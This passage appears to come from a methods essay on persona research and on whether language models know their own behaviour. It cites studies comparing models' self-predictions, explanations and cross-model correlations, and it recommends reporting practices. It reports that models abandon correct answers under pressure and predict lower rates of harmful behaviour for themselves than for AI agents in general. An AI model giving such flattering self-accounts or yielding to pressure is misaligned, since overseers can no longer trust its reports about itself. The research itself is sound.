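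A model's explanations of its decisions also contain a little information that other models can't supply. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient. Reading the first model's explanation eliminated 30% to 36% of their prediction errors, depending on the model family, while reading an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer eliminated 28% to 33%. The advantage of the model's own explanation was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, or roughly 5% to 12% of the benefit. This advantage was statistically reliable in all five families, but the comparison did not control for similarity.

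The evidence closest to a persona study is less favorable to self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models, counting three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine tests of behavior. In one test, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in different exam subjects. Each model then predicted its own rates.

| What the researchers used as the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
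|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | .04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | .24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | .28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |

The .35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes random error, so comparing it with a single model's correlation is unfair. In a one-to-one comparison, a model's answers correlated at .27 with its own behavior and at .25 with another model's. The same-source excess was only .02, using nearly the same calculation as in the crossed design.

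On the tests where AI agents had to follow a company's policies, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model, so there was much that a model could have known about itself. But the models' answers seem to have reflected a general idea of how AI assistants behave. That idea would be nearly the same in every model, so the excess would be small even though much of the agreement came from a shared source.

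When Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' average behavior, the predictions made after seeing the questions still correlated at .12 with the model's own behavior (95% confidence interval .05 to .20). This may reflect some signal specific to the model, but they caution that it could include general knowledge not captured by the average.

The one clear effect of phrasing the question in the first person was to make the answers more flattering. When a high rate meant harmful behavior, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates .15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

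None of these studies used personas. A model might predict how it will play a stern shopkeeper better than it predicts its own faults, because the prompt describes the character and the model may be less biased in her favor than in its own. Until someone runs the crossed design with real models, it will be hard to say how much of a same-source excess in persona research comes from the model's knowledge of how it plays the persona.

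### What to report

A reader can judge a persona study's correlation only if the paper includes these details:

- Which model versions or people answered, acted and rated.
- Whether the questionnaire was visible during the task, and whether the raters could see the persona prompt.
- What share of the items was reverse-keyed, and whether option labels were shuffled.
- The full persona prompts, and how strongly any stated trait level correlates with the self-report and with the behavior.
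- What counts as one case, and how many cases there are.
- The reliability of both measures across separate conversations.
- At least one cross-model correlation beside the same-model one, with an interval for the difference.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* shows that one researcher can combine most of these safeguards. Contreras also preregistered the plan and listed every departure from it. The human scores were based on a median of 37 ratings per model.

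### When one source is enough

Some questions don't require separate sources. Zhang and colleagues used same-source correlations to rank ways of writing personas, which is reasonable if the shared model inflates every method's score by a similar amount. The main risk is that one method produces simpler characters. They point out that a summary of a conversation may leave out personal details, which would make the persona easier to play consistently without making it more like the user.

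A same-source correlation is also good enough to check that a model has understood a persona prompt, or to screen out personas that contradict themselves.

The most important exception is when the goal is only to predict behavior. A shop owner who plans to use model A wants to know only whether A's questionnaire answers predict the discounts it gives. If a fixed rule, rather than a model, counts the discounts and the test resembles real use, it hardly matters whether kindness or a habit of saying yes links the answers to the discounts, because the discounts cost the owner the same amount. But the owner would have to repeat the test after every model update, because an update could remove the habit even if Marta's prompt stayed the same.
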